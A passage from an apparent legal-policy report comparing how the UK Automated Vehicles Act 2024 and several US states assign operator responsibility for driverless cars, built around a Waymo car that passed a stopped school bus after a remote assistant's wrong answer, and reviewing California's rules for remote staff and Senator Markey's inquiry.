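The Secretary of State can order a company to produce someone for interview, and that person may be a remote adviser. Under section 19, they need only have done paid work for the company, "in whatever capacity". They need no other connection with the United Kingdom and can attend by video. This power partly addresses the Law Commission's concern about gathering evidence from remote staff abroad. It applies to advisers as well as drivers, whereas the Commission's proposed ban on driving from overseas would cover only drivers.

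A company that fails to take reasonable steps to get the person to attend the interview commits an offence. So does a named individual who knows about the notice and does not attend without a reasonable excuse. British authorities may find it hard to enforce this against someone in another country. In most criminal cases, prosecutors cannot use an interviewee's statements against that person, which gives a remote adviser some reason to be frank. It is less clear whether a contractor's employee does paid work "for" the licensed company, although the phrase "in whatever capacity" suggests a broad reading.

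### The licensing proposals and the replies

The Act leaves the operator's detailed duties to regulations that the government has not yet written. The Department for Transport proposes that operators should keep the ultimate legal and regulatory responsibility for overseeing journeys even if they contract out maintenance, data management or remote operations. techUK accepted this, and wants operators to be free to use contractors while remaining responsible for safe and lawful outcomes. Under this approach, if a call centre's employee gives a wrong answer, the regulator can pursue the licensed operator and leave it to recover what it can from the call centre under their contract.

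The department wants remote assistance not to be safety critical, and its examples of such assistance are identifying objects and suggesting trajectories. techUK expects early services to rely mainly on vehicles that propose a solution and ask a person to agree. The Michigan agent's task was closer to identifying an object, but the agent's answer was still safety critical.

If the rule against safety-critical assistance becomes law, it will matter which company has to obey it. If the rule is a condition of the operator's licence, the operator could be responsible for answering a question that the vehicle should never have sent. The self-driving entity could then point to the operator's breach and argue for the "wholly caused" exception. If the rule is a condition of the vehicle's authorisation, it would fall on the entity, which decides what questions the vehicle sends.

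techUK has suggested that an operator's licence application might reflect requirements set by the self-driving entity or the manufacturer, which raises a similar issue. Section 13 allows licences to carry binding conditions, and operators have good reason to read these closely because an entity that helped to write them could also make it easier for itself to rely on the exception.

The replies differ most over how strict the rules should be at first. techUK opposes external training standards and separate licences for remote assistants. It would rather each company justify its arrangements in its safety case, the documented argument that its service is safe. It also wants auditable logs of interventions and decisions. The law firm DAC Beachcroft argues for putting safety first even where the regulations impose significant costs. It wants government to re-examine the rules once it has data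 from real services, because tightening them only after incidents would damage public confidence. For remote advice, starting with strict rules and reviewing them later seems safer, since a company's safety case may not show how its staff will misread an unfamiliar scene. techUK's proposed logs would be useful under either approach.

### The other "operator" on the road

British haulage law already has an "operator", the company that holds a goods vehicle operator's licence. Weightmans points out that a company running driverless lorries could need both that licence and a no-user-in-charge operator's licence, and that the two are not necessarily the same legal concept. Officials sometimes use the word for a person too, as when the department's call for evidence refers to driving a vehicle "using a remote operator", meaning an individual at a desk.

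The new operator's licence and the existing haulage licence both cover the company's reputation, finances, maintenance and prevention of overloading. The department has said that the new licence will supplement the old one, and asked which haulage rules it should remove or change for driverless lorries. Section 13 also allows ministers to give functions in the new scheme to the traffic commissioners, who oversee the haulage scheme. Weightmans sees a practical difficulty with the daily walkaround check, which depends on having a driver. Van companies may notice the change more than haulage companies, because many have never needed an operator's licence and would need one to run vans with nobody on board.

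A wrong answer from a remote adviser falls under the new licence, because its holder must detect and respond to problems on the journey. But if a lorry set off with a faulty sensor and its remote adviser then misread the poor image, both licences could be at risk.

### What is in force in late 2026

Very little of this applies yet. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, as revised to 12 June 2026, marks Part 1 as prospective. That part contains both organisational roles, the notices and the information offences. Ministers have also yet to appoint a start date for the section 53 offence. The government had not published its response to the call for evidence by 28 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* sets a target of having the regulations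 ready by the second half of 2027.

A few provisions of the Automated Vehicles Act have started. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that, since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving equipment and software. The permit scheme for automated taxis and buses began in May without section 84, which contains the civil sanctions for breaking its rules. From 7 January 2027, companies will not be able to market a vehicle to the public as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such.

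Services are arriving before the scheme that should govern them. Ministers opened applications for a pilot of self-driving taxis and buses on 22 May 2026. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that nobody had yet launched a fully autonomous passenger service in Europe. It added that the government needed Transport for London's consent before issuing a permit for one in London. By 9 November, customers in London could use Uber to book rides in vehicles from the British company Wayve, with a licensed driver on board, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Answer 65 driverless car questions before industry takes shape*. Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu were preparing services in the city.

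If one of those supervised cars acted on a wrong remote answer today, there would be no authorised self-driving entity or licensed operator to receive a notice. The driver on board would probably be responsible under ordinary traffic law, because their job is to watch the road and step in. This arrangement no longer works when there is no driver on board.

### The school bus under the 2024 Act

If the whole scheme were in force, Britain had a school bus rule like the one in Texas, and Waymo held both roles, the Jaguar would have committed an infraction when it passed the stop arms. The driving system was engaged, and a human driver who did the same would have broken the law. The "No" from Michigan would not change that. The Act contains no driving rules of its own, so without a school bus rule the regulator would have to argue that passing the bus amounted to something more general, such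 as careless driving.

Waymo, as self-driving entity, could receive a notice unless the exception applied. To act against Waymo as operator, the regulator would need to identify a licensing requirement that it had broken in that role, and an agent's wrong answer is not automatically a breach. If the regulations required trained staff, clear images and enough time to reply, an agent could have all three and still misread the bus. The operator would then have complied, and the self-driving entity would be responsible for the infraction.

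Even if there was a breach, it would be hard to show that the breach "wholly caused" the infraction, because the car sent an ambiguous question and set off after a one-word reply. Since the Act counts electronic equipment outside the vehicle as part of the vehicle's equipment, the system that displayed the question on the agent's screen is probably the self-driving entity's responsibility too.

The Jaguar stopped for the bus and then passed it. The software defect behind Waymo's December 2025 recall could make its cars do the same. If the software was prone to doing this without an answer from a remote agent, the agent's mistake may have been only part of the cause.

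Waymo would be both the self-driving entity and the licensed operator, so it would be answerable whether or not the exception applied. The exception would still affect what Waymo had to change. A notice for the infraction could require it to take steps to prevent similar infractions across all the vehicles for which it is the self-driving entity, such as changing what a car does after a remote reply. A notice for a licensing breach would concern its duties as operator, such as how it trains and supervises its agents. The regulator could issue both notices.

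The exception would matter far more if one company supplied the driving system and another, the operator, employed the advisers. The supplier would want to show that the operator's failure was the whole cause, and the operator that the question put to the adviser was badly designed. The regulator would need records from both companies to decide between these claims, and section 14 allows regulations to require each company to collect and share them.

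The agent would not receive a notice or penalty for the answer, but could have to describe, by video from Michigan, what was on the screen. The regulator could also suspend the authorisation while it investigated, based on this incident alone, though it was far from Waymo's only violation in Austin. If Waymo had told a British regulator that every car had a working fix when some did not, section 24 could apply, and the company would have to prove that it had first taken all reasonable precautions. The 14-year offence would not apply, because the Jaguar injured nobody.

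## How US states name an operator by statute

British law keeps its ordinary test of driving and holds companies responsible when no human driver meets it. Many US states instead have a deeming rule in their traffic codes that specifies in advance who counts as the operator. *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lists 28 states with rules on deploying these vehicles, although Virginia's cover only a pilot of driverless crash-cushion trucks at road works. Another eight states have rules only for testing, and 14 have no specific rules.

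Without a deeming rule, a state's general definitions of "driver" and "operator" apply. The *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019) is a model law from the Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers. According to its commentary, states write and interpret those definitions so broadly that an occupant, the owner and the manufacturer might all face enforcement over the same journey.

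### Texas: from the system's owner to the system

For eight years, Texas named the owner of the automated driving system as the operator. The Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2023) preserves the old section 545.453, which made the owner the operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and vehicle laws, whether or not the owner was in the car. This limited the rule to tickets and similar matters, so the parties to an injury claim could still argue about who had been operating the car. The section also treated the system, rather than its owner, as licensed to drive.

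The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, struck this out. Under the new section 545.454, "the automated driving system is the operator of the vehicle" while it is engaged, "including for purposes of assessing compliance" with traffic law. The change from "solely" to "including" suggests that the system may be the operator for other purposes too, though the section does not list any. Citations go to the vehicle's owner, or to the authorization holder if the vehicle is running under a state authorization for commercial driverless service. Texas no longer requires a licence while the system is driving, so it no longer treats the software as licensed.

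The new wording took effect on 1 September 2025, according to *Vehicle Operators* (2026), a copy of the section from the legal research service Counsel Stack. Companies have had to hold an authorization since 28 May 2026, according to *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The citation for the Jaguar that passed the bus in January would therefore have gone to the car's owner. If the same thing happened now, it would go to the authorization holder. Waymo owns its cars, so the result for Waymo is probably the same.

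The change matters more to private buyers. Suppose a privately owned car running Nuro's system passed a stopped bus on bad remote advice. Under the old rule, the operator was the owner of the driving system, which could well have been Nuro, since a company that licenses its software usually still owns it. That reading could be challenged, because the old law took its definition of "owner" from the vehicle registration rules. The new rule is clearer but harsher on the buyer, who receives the citation as owner of the car.

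### Georgia: whoever causes the car to move

In Georgia, the operator can be the person who set an automated vehicle moving. The Georgia General Assembly's *SB 219* (2017), in the version that a committee put forward, kept the usual definition of an operator as someone who drives or physically controls a vehicle, and added anyone "who causes an automated motor vehicle to move or travel" with its driving system engaged. That person does not have to be in or near the vehicle. The state's current rules are consistent with this definition. Under Counsel Stack's *O.C.G.A. § 40-8-11* (2026), a person may "operate" a fully autonomous vehicle with no human driver present, which makes sense only if the operator can be somewhere else.

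The person who "causes" a robotaxi to travel is most naturally the company that sends it out, but the word could also describe a passenger who orders a ride. It arguably describes the agent in Michigan too, because the Jaguar was standing still with its system engaged and moved after the agent answered "No". Georgia's wording is among the most likely of those considered here to cover a remote adviser, although nobody seems to have drafted it with advisers in mind.

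The consequences could be serious. School Transportation News' *Georgia Gov Signs Law Following Fatal Illegal Passing Incident* reports that since 2024, passing a stopped school bus while children are getting on or off has been a high and aggravated misdemeanor in Georgia, with a fine of at least $1,000, 12 months in jail or both. A court would probably hesitate to expose a remote worker to jail for answering a question, and courts generally read criminal statutes narrowly. The better reading is that "causes" refers to starting the journey, and that a prosecutor should look to the company. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta* describes a Waymo car passing a stopped bus that was letting children off. Clint Crowe, a legislator who had co-sponsored the tougher penalties, said afterward that "we have to think about how they're going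 to comply with the law".

Georgia legislators also had before them HB 248, a bill that would have made the manufacturer the vehicle's sole driver. Under that bill, neither the passenger nor the Michigan agent could have been the driver. In *Legislative Shout Outs to Georgia and Virginia*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2017) praised the bill as imperfect but thoughtful.

### Florida and Tennessee: the system itself

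Florida once had a rule like Georgia's. Under the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), the operator was the person who caused the vehicle's technology to engage, even from outside the vehicle, and the section allowed people with a driver's licence to operate an autonomous vehicle. That suited a motorist switching on their own car better than a company with a fleet. The legislature replaced the rule in 2019. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) now provides that the engaged system "shall be deemed to be the operator of an autonomous vehicle" for the purposes of the traffic chapter, unless the context requires otherwise. In June 2026 the Florida lawyer Vivien Smatko still described the section as naming the system as the operator. Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous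 Vehicles in Florida*, found no reported Florida decision on an injury claim involving a fully autonomous vehicle.

In the same chapter, the Florida Senate's *316.003 Definitions* (2025) defines a "person" as a human being, firm, partnership, association or corporation, which leaves out software. A Florida robotaxi therefore has an operator that is not a person, and section 316.85 does not specify who should receive its tickets. For small delivery robots that use pavements, the legislature instead defined the operator as the "entity or its agent" that controls or monitors the robot, expressly excluding customers and anyone who only arranges or dispatches a delivery. A similar definition would have given robotaxis an operator that could pay a fine.

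The Tennessee Code's *Liability for accidents involving an ADS-operated vehicle* (2017) also treats the system as the driver or operator, but only when it is fully engaged and "operated reasonably and in compliance with manufacturer instructions and warnings". The rule is used to decide whether the vehicle's owner or lessee is liable for an injury and who is liable for breaking traffic law. It mainly protects an owner who used the system properly. If someone used it unreasonably, the rule no longer applies and ordinary law determines who the driver was. A company that ran its remote staff carelessly might lose the protection in this way if running the staff is part of operating the system, which the section does not settle.

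Tennessee went further than Florida by counting the system as a person, according to The Drive's *Automated Driving Systems Are Considered People in Tennessee*. But police still had nobody to ticket. The legislature addressed this nine years later in SB 2253, which became law on 13 April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *SB 2253*, 2026). Police can now mail a notice of violation or a citation to the registered owner, and must do so within 20 business days, as NewsChannel 5's *Police in Nashville can now issue Waymo traffic citations under new law* reported. Waymo worked with Nashville's government on the bill and welcomed it. The company had little to lose, since a traffic fine is small compared with the cost of running a fleet.

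### The uniform act: a company that volunteers

The Uniform Law Commission was dissatisfied with the idea that either individuals or computers drive these vehicles. In its commentary, it describes the companies that develop and deploy the vehicles as the drivers, and the act gives such a company the legal role of "automated-driving provider". Smith, who had praised the Georgia manufacturer bill, was the act's reporter, the person who does much of the drafting.

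A company becomes a provider by declaring itself one to the state. To qualify, it must have taken a substantial part in developing a driving system, submitted a safety self-assessment to NHTSA, or registered there as a manufacturer. It must then state, under penalty of perjury, that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities and that sufficient evidence shows its vehicles can obey the rules of the road. It must also appoint the state agency to accept legal papers on its behalf, so a claimant does not have to pursue it abroad. The agency can investigate these statements at any time, at the company's expense, and can withdraw its recognition of the company.

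The act gives companies a strong reason to volunteer as the driver, though nobody can force them to. An owner can register an automated vehicle only if a provider has designated it as one of its own. Unregistered vehicles cannot use public roads, so a manufacturer that refused to be the driver would be selling cars that its customers could not use there.

Once it has designated a vehicle, the provider is "the exclusive operator of the vehicle under automated operation". It needs no driving licence, but it must take reasonable steps to comply with the rules of the road, and it is responsible for any violation even if it took them. The commentary gives the example of an automaker that sells automated cars to consumers and declares itself their provider. The buyers register the cars, but the automaker receives the speeding tickets. If Nuro's system were in a private car, the ticket for passing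 the bus would go to whichever company had declared itself the provider, and the owner at home would not be involved.

If a vehicle's home state and the state it travels to have both adopted the act, the provider is the driver in both. If the home state has not adopted it, the other state uses its general definitions.

States have been free to depart from the uniform act. *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* examined the act for that state, where a legislative committee later preferred a simpler rule. The committee's reported version of the Alabama Legislature's *SB226* (2024) deemed the vehicle's owner to be the operator.

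### Remote people in the definitions

Most of these rules were written with two places in mind, the driver's seat and the software. Someone in an office fits awkwardly.

Utah's definitions, reproduced by Counsel Stack, describe a human driver as a natural person who performs all or part of the driving task in real time. They expressly include a "remote driver", who must hold a valid licence. A separate role, the "driverless operation dispatcher", covers whoever puts a vehicle into service by engaging its system. The definitions have no term for a person who only advises.

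This omission is a problem because Utah's list of driving tasks includes "object and event detection, recognition, classification, and response preparation". The Michigan agent looked at a scene and classified it while the car waited. Read literally, the statute makes that part of the driving task, and a person who performs part of the task in real time is a human driver. There are good grounds for rejecting this reading, since a remote driver must also "operate" the vehicle, and a system can take in a fact from outside and still perform the whole task itself. But the argument is still available because the text excludes only strategic functions, such as scheduling trips and choosing destinations, from the driving task.

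Florida's definition closes that gap by also excluding the "provision of event-based information, advice, instruction, or revised goals" from the driving task. An answer about whether a bus has its signals on is event-based information, so the agent would not have been driving.

Florida nevertheless regulates some remote workers. It defines a "remote human operator" as someone outside the vehicle who "engages or monitors" it, and requires that person to be in the United States and hold a US driving licence. Waymo maintains that its agents do not monitor its cars, but an agent who studies live pictures to answer a question is arguably monitoring for those few seconds. "Engages" might also mean no more than interacting with the car. If either argument is right, the agent in Novi would need a licence, and Waymo could not use its agents in the Philippines for cars in Florida. Even then, the system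 would remain the deemed operator while it was engaged, even though the statute calls the remote person an operator.

Texas defines a "human driver" as a person in the vehicle. A company that carried paying passengers in an automated car steered entirely from an office would therefore be running it "without a human driver" and would need an authorization. The only remote worker in the Texas bill is a "fleet support specialist", whom firefighters, police and ambulance crews must be able to reach while the vehicle is in operation. The bill does not cover what that person may tell the car.

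The uniform act does not cover remote driving but, according to its commentary, does cover automated vehicles that rely on a distant human for instructions and information. Automated operation ends only when a human driver or operator deliberately does something inconsistent with the system continuing to drive. Answering a question is consistent with the system driving, so the provider would still have been the exclusive operator when the Jaguar moved off.

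Under the commentary, if a human reasonably ends automated operation to avoid an imminent danger that the system caused, a court may also treat automated operation as continuing until the danger has passed. British law gives no such protection to a remote driver who takes control of a badly placed car.

### The school bus in four states

Suppose the events of January 12 happened today in each of four states, with Waymo as the owner and no person on board. All four have laws against passing a stopped school bus, and none requires a licensed driver for this kind of vehicle, according to IIHS. Under Florida's *322.015 Exemption* (Florida Senate, 2025), the whole driver-licensing chapter does not apply when such a vehicle runs without a human operator.

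| State | Who receives the citation | Who must hold a driving licence | Whether the remote adviser appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The holder of the commercial authorization | Nobody | No, apart from a specialist for emergency crews to contact |
| Georgia | Whoever "causes" the car to travel, most naturally Waymo | Nobody for the car | Not by name, but "causes" could describe the adviser |
| Tennessee | The registered owner, by post | Nobody | No |
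| Florida | The system is the operator, and section 316.85 names no recipient | Nobody for the car, but a "remote human operator" must hold one | Advice is outside the driving task, but monitoring may bring the adviser in |

Florida allows cameras on school buses. The cameras record the vehicle rather than its driver, so a ticket based on their footage would probably go to Waymo as the owner, much as it did in Austin. An officer who saw the violation in person would have a harder time issuing a ticket.

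### Whether a named operator is enough

A deeming rule makes it clear to police who the operator is. An officer on East Oltorf Street could not have known that a person in Michigan had told the car there was no school bus with active signals, but would not have needed to under Texas law. The officer only has to establish that the car passed the bus with its system engaged and find out who holds the authorization. Under *MacDonagh*, a British court would have to examine what the remote person did.

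If a statute names only the software as the operator, a violation that injures nobody may have no consequences, because software cannot pay a fine. Tennessee and Texas have both added rules on who receives the ticket, and *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains that California police can issue notices to manufacturers from July 2026. These changes suggest that the original rules were incomplete. Texas still has a small gap, because the system is the operator of any vehicle it is driving, but the citation rule covers only vehicles that can drive without a human on standby. The rule therefore does not apply to a car that may ask its occupant to take over.

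Defenders of the system-as-operator model can reply that the companies remain answerable in other ways, such as civil liability. Tennessee's section preserves product liability and common law claims, and the uniform act does not displace other remedies. But such claims would not have helped on January 12, when nobody was hurt.

Texas can also enforce its rules through the permit. Under *S.B. No. 2807*, a business that carries passengers or goods in driverless vehicles without an authorization commits a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offence. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorization, and the public can send it safety complaints. Losing permission to run in Austin would cost Waymo far more than tickets would.

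The department's power is limited. It must approve any application that meets the requirements, and an authorization does not expire. To act on safety grounds, it must find that a vehicle is "not in safe operational condition" and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must then give the company a reasonable period to fix the problem, and it can impose the sanction only if the company fails to do so. A company that contests the decision is entitled to a hearing within 60 days of the department's final determination, and the authorization is automatically restored if the hearing does not take place in time. The bill also bars cities from regulating automated vehicles.

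One wrong answer from a remote agent would be hard to fit into this test. The Jaguar's brakes and sensors may have been working properly, and "safe operational condition" describes a faulty car better than a badly run operations centre. Waymo's 24 violations in Austin would make a stronger case, since children were getting on or off those buses. Even then, Waymo could respond by certifying that it had fixed the problem, though the violations continued after it gave NHTSA a similar assurance in December.

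The uniform act handles this better. The company that receives the ticket is also legally the driver, and it can lose the recognition its vehicles need to be registered. Its duty to take reasonable steps to comply with the rules of the road could cover how it uses remote staff. A regulator could ask whether the question sent to Michigan was reasonable, without deciding whether the agent was driving.

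In Texas, police can issue the same citation for a software fault as for a wrong answer from a remote adviser, and they do not have to find out which it was. The company has to explain only after the department finds that its vehicle endangers the public, when it must certify how it corrected the problem. The bill's examples of corrections include changes to the driving system and "operational measures", which could include new training or better questions for the people who advise the cars.

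## Rules for the remote staff themselves

A Texas police officer can cite a driverless car without knowing whether anyone advised it or whether that person had any training. California also holds the company responsible for what its cars do, but it regulates the people in the operations centre too. On 28 April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted regulations that define two kinds of remote worker and set conditions for each. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the whole package the most comprehensive in the nation.

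### Why California wrote them

California passed its first law on autonomous vehicles in 2012 and has allowed cars with nobody in the driver's seat since 2018. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could respond to a company's violations only by suspending or revoking its permit. According to a briefing for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV did not want to shut Cruise down when its robotaxis blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections in August 2023, so it arranged for the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video of the crash before the dragging began.

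San Francisco's public safety officials had complained about such incidents, and the legislature responded in 2024 with AB 1777. The act requires companies to run a phone line for emergency services, and it requires that a remote human be able to immobilise a car. It also lets officials order driverless cars out of an area and created the notice that police now issue to manufacturers.

The DMV included these requirements in a much wider set of rules, which went through three rounds of public comment. The last round closed on 5 February 2026, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). Senator Markey had written to the seven companies two days earlier, so his findings came too late to shape the text.

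### Remote drivers and remote assistants

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote driver as a natural person outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task" in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. "Dynamic driving task" is the engineering term for the moment-to-moment work of driving.

A remote assistant is also outside the driver's seat, but provides "information or advice" so that the vehicle can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. An assistant can also give the vehicle new goals or tasks, or alert it that it needs to stop safely. The definition excludes remote driving. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same definitions and staffing rules to commercial services.

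The Michigan agent who answered "No" fits the second definition well. Someone could still argue, as Utah's wording allows, that classifying an object is part of driving, but that argument is much weaker in California because the state has a separate category for people who supply information.

Tesla's practice of letting staff drive a car at up to 10 mph would be remote driving under these rules. Waymo's tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder is harder to classify. The agent makes the car move without steering it, which could count as performing part of the driving task in real time. If the DMV took that view, every agent who used the tool on a California road would need a permit.

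The regulations define two driving modes, and a car that someone is steering from an office is in neither. A car is in "autonomous mode" when its system is doing the driving, and in "conventional mode" when a driver physically in the driver's seat controls it. But the regulations define "driver" broadly enough to include the person in the office, so that person could presumably get an ordinary traffic ticket.

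### Licences, training and the ability to stop the car

The DMV asks much more of a remote driver than of a remote assistant.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual permit from the DMV | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the previous three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash that hurt or killed anyone, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
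| Fatigue | The company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No requirement |
| Training | Certification for each type of driving task | Certification for each type of request |
| Stopping the car | Must be able to do it | Must be able to do it |

Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also meet federal standards for commercial drivers, follow limits on working hours and take part in drug and alcohol testing. The adopted text requires permits only for remote drivers, although the DMV's announcement refers to "permitting and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants", which could suggest that assistants need them too.

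The certification rule is probably the most useful one for assistants. A company may send a request only to someone it has trained, assessed and certified for that type of request. For example, it could not send a question about a school bus to a new recruit trained only to approve detours. It must also keep a current list of who can answer what, and explain to the DMV how it assigns requests and sets staffing levels. But the company designs the training and the test, so it decides how strict the certification is.

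The rules barely cover what an assistant may tell a vehicle. One exception is that nobody, including a remote assistant, may choose a diversion route for a heavy truck using only a general mapping service such as Google Maps, because those services do not show which roads are legal for a truck of that size.

It seems a mistake to leave fatigue out of the rules for remote assistants. An assistant may be more likely to misread a scene late in a shift, and wrong advice can send a car past a stop sign, the same mistake a tired driver might make.

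California requires remote assistants to be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. In Britain, the Law Commission had difficulty deciding whether a remote person who presses a stop button is braking and therefore driving. California avoids this problem by still classing these staff as assistants. The requirement mainly benefits emergency crews, who must be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.

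An assistant's licence must be "valid", but the rules do not specify who must issue it. They require the company to record the licence number and the "jurisdiction of issuance", which suggests the DMV expects licences from other places. On that reading, a Philippine licence would qualify, although the DMV could argue that only a licence valid for driving in California counts.

### The notice goes to the company

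These duties do not make an assistant legally responsible for a car's traffic violation. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a car break a traffic law while its system is driving can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer. The officer records the alleged violation, the time, the place and the licence plate, and confirms that the system was engaged. If the officer has stopped the car, they leave the notice inside with the registration and insurance papers. Otherwise, they send copies to the manufacturer and the DMV.

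The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it as a priority because the driving put people at risk. The company does not have to explain the violation by that deadline, and the notice carries no fine under the regulations.

In California, the notice goes to the manufacturer even if a private person owns the car, while in Texas that owner would receive the citation. California defines a manufacturer as either a company that builds the vehicle or one that adds autonomous technology to it, so two companies might qualify for a car running Nuro's system. The obvious recipient would be the one that holds the permit.

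The notice matters mainly because the DMV can then ask for sensor data, video and the commands that the system issued. A notice is also one of the grounds on which the DMV can demand a full account of an incident, including every contributing factor, and a wrong answer from a remote assistant would be one. If the Jaguar had passed the bus in California and an officer had seen it, the DMV could have asked Waymo about the exchange with the remote assistant in Michigan without first finding that the car was dangerous. Texas must make that finding before a company has to certify how it fixed a problem.

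The DMV can now also restrict a permit when suspension would be excessive. It can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours, rule out certain weather, or require a person on board. Cruise agreed to similar restrictions in 2023, but the DMV no longer needs a company's agreement to impose them. The company can have them lifted by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV can act at once if there is an imminent hazard.

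Whether a company can lose its permit over an assistant's mistake depends on the kind of permit. For test fleets, the DMV can take action over anything an employee or contractor does or fails to do that makes the operation unreasonably risky. The rules on commercial fleets have a similar clause for new permits, but not for suspensions. The DMV can suspend a commercial permit if the company breaks the rules on remote staff, for instance by using an assistant without the right certification. If a certified assistant misreads a scene, the company may not have broken any rule. To suspend the permit, the DMV would then have to rely on its general power to act against unreasonable risk, and that clause refers to "testing", even though it appears in the rules on commercial service. Restricting the permit would be easier to justify.

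### What seven companies told Senator Markey

California wrote its rules without much public information about remote staff. The fullest account comes from an inquiry that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, opened in February 2026. He sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions each.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff intervene, so nobody outside them can tell whether mistakes like the one in Austin occur once in a thousand answers or once in ten million. Those rates would call for very different responses. California requires companies with driverless fleets to report "vehicle immobilizations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it, and to state whether they tried remote assistance first. But a car that gets an answer from remote staff and drives on is not immobilised, so the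 Austin exchange would not have appeared in these reports.

The companies differ most in where their remote staff work and what driving licences they hold. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that only Waymo uses overseas staff, who make up about half of its remote assistants. It also found that Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than a US one. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute because road rules vary by place, and that foreign law may protect data less well.

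The objection about road rules is reasonable, but requiring a licence is a crude way to meet it, because a licence also shows that someone can physically control a car, which an assistant does not need to do. All of Motional's remote assistants hold US licences except a few whose physical disabilities prevent them from getting one. California's rule has no exception for such people, so they could not advise cars there, while a Waymo agent in the Philippines perhaps could. Testing assistants on the traffic laws where the cars run would meet the objection more directly.

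The third difference is latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the remote worker. Markey's office gives these one-way figures in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Declined to give one | Declined to give one |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | None reported |
| Nuro | 200 | None reported |
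| Tesla | Declined to give one | Declined to give one |
| Waymo | 150 for US staff, 250 for overseas staff | None reported |
| Zoox | None reported | 333 |

Waymo reported a delay two-thirds longer for overseas staff, though it argued that network infrastructure matters more than distance. The difference is a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels a little over 4 feet.

The importance of delay depends on what the remote person is doing. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An assistant who takes several seconds to study a scene adds far more delay than the network does. Tesla's missing figures therefore matter most, because its staff can drive the car remotely.

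In California, a company that wants to run driverless cars must state its average and maximum delays in its safety case and describe how it tested that the service works despite them. The state does not set a maximum delay. The requirement gives the DMV figures that two companies withheld from a senator. The public may not see them, because companies can redact information they can justify as confidential.

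### The companies' answer, and the bus

All seven companies assured Markey that their systems can drive safely without remote help and would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that if a worker's view of the scene is out of date, "the robotaxi would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo wrote that its automated driving system "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate." If these statements are right, the qualifications of remote staff matter less, because the car would reject their dangerous advice.

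Several companies added that a car which cannot reach its remote staff in time will normally pull over or otherwise put itself in a safe state. Markey's office sees this as an admission that the cars depend on remote staff. They do, in the sense that a car that has to stop when nobody answers cannot finish every trip alone, but a cautious designer would also want the car to stop in that situation. The harm from stopping is usually delay and obstruction, as in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out and Waymo cars stopped in the road.

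Waymo's system may be able to reject suggestions, but it did not reject the wrong answer in Austin. The car had requested a fact that it probably had little means of checking.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US licence, whether the information was out of date, and why the car went ahead anyway. A missing licence or outdated information is unlikely to explain the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, and the staff without US licences work overseas. The bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them. A ban on overseas staff, a US licence requirement and a limit on delay probably would not have prevented the incident.

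California's rules come closer to addressing the problem. Waymo would have had to certify the agent for this type of request, and its safety case would have had to describe what agents see and how that helps them understand the scene. But a company could meet both requirements and still send an agent an ambiguous question. The rules don't require a car to check an answer before acting on it, or to send the question to a second person when the answer contradicts the car's reason for stopping. Either safeguard would have been more useful on East Oltorf Street than any rule about the agent's licence.

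There is still a case for regulating the staff. The Austin incident is the only one of its kind publicly known in detail, and the companies have not disclosed enough to show whether it is typical. An assistant who does not know a local traffic rule could give a wrong answer that fits the car's sensor data, and nothing in that data would lead the car to reject it.

### The request for a federal investigation

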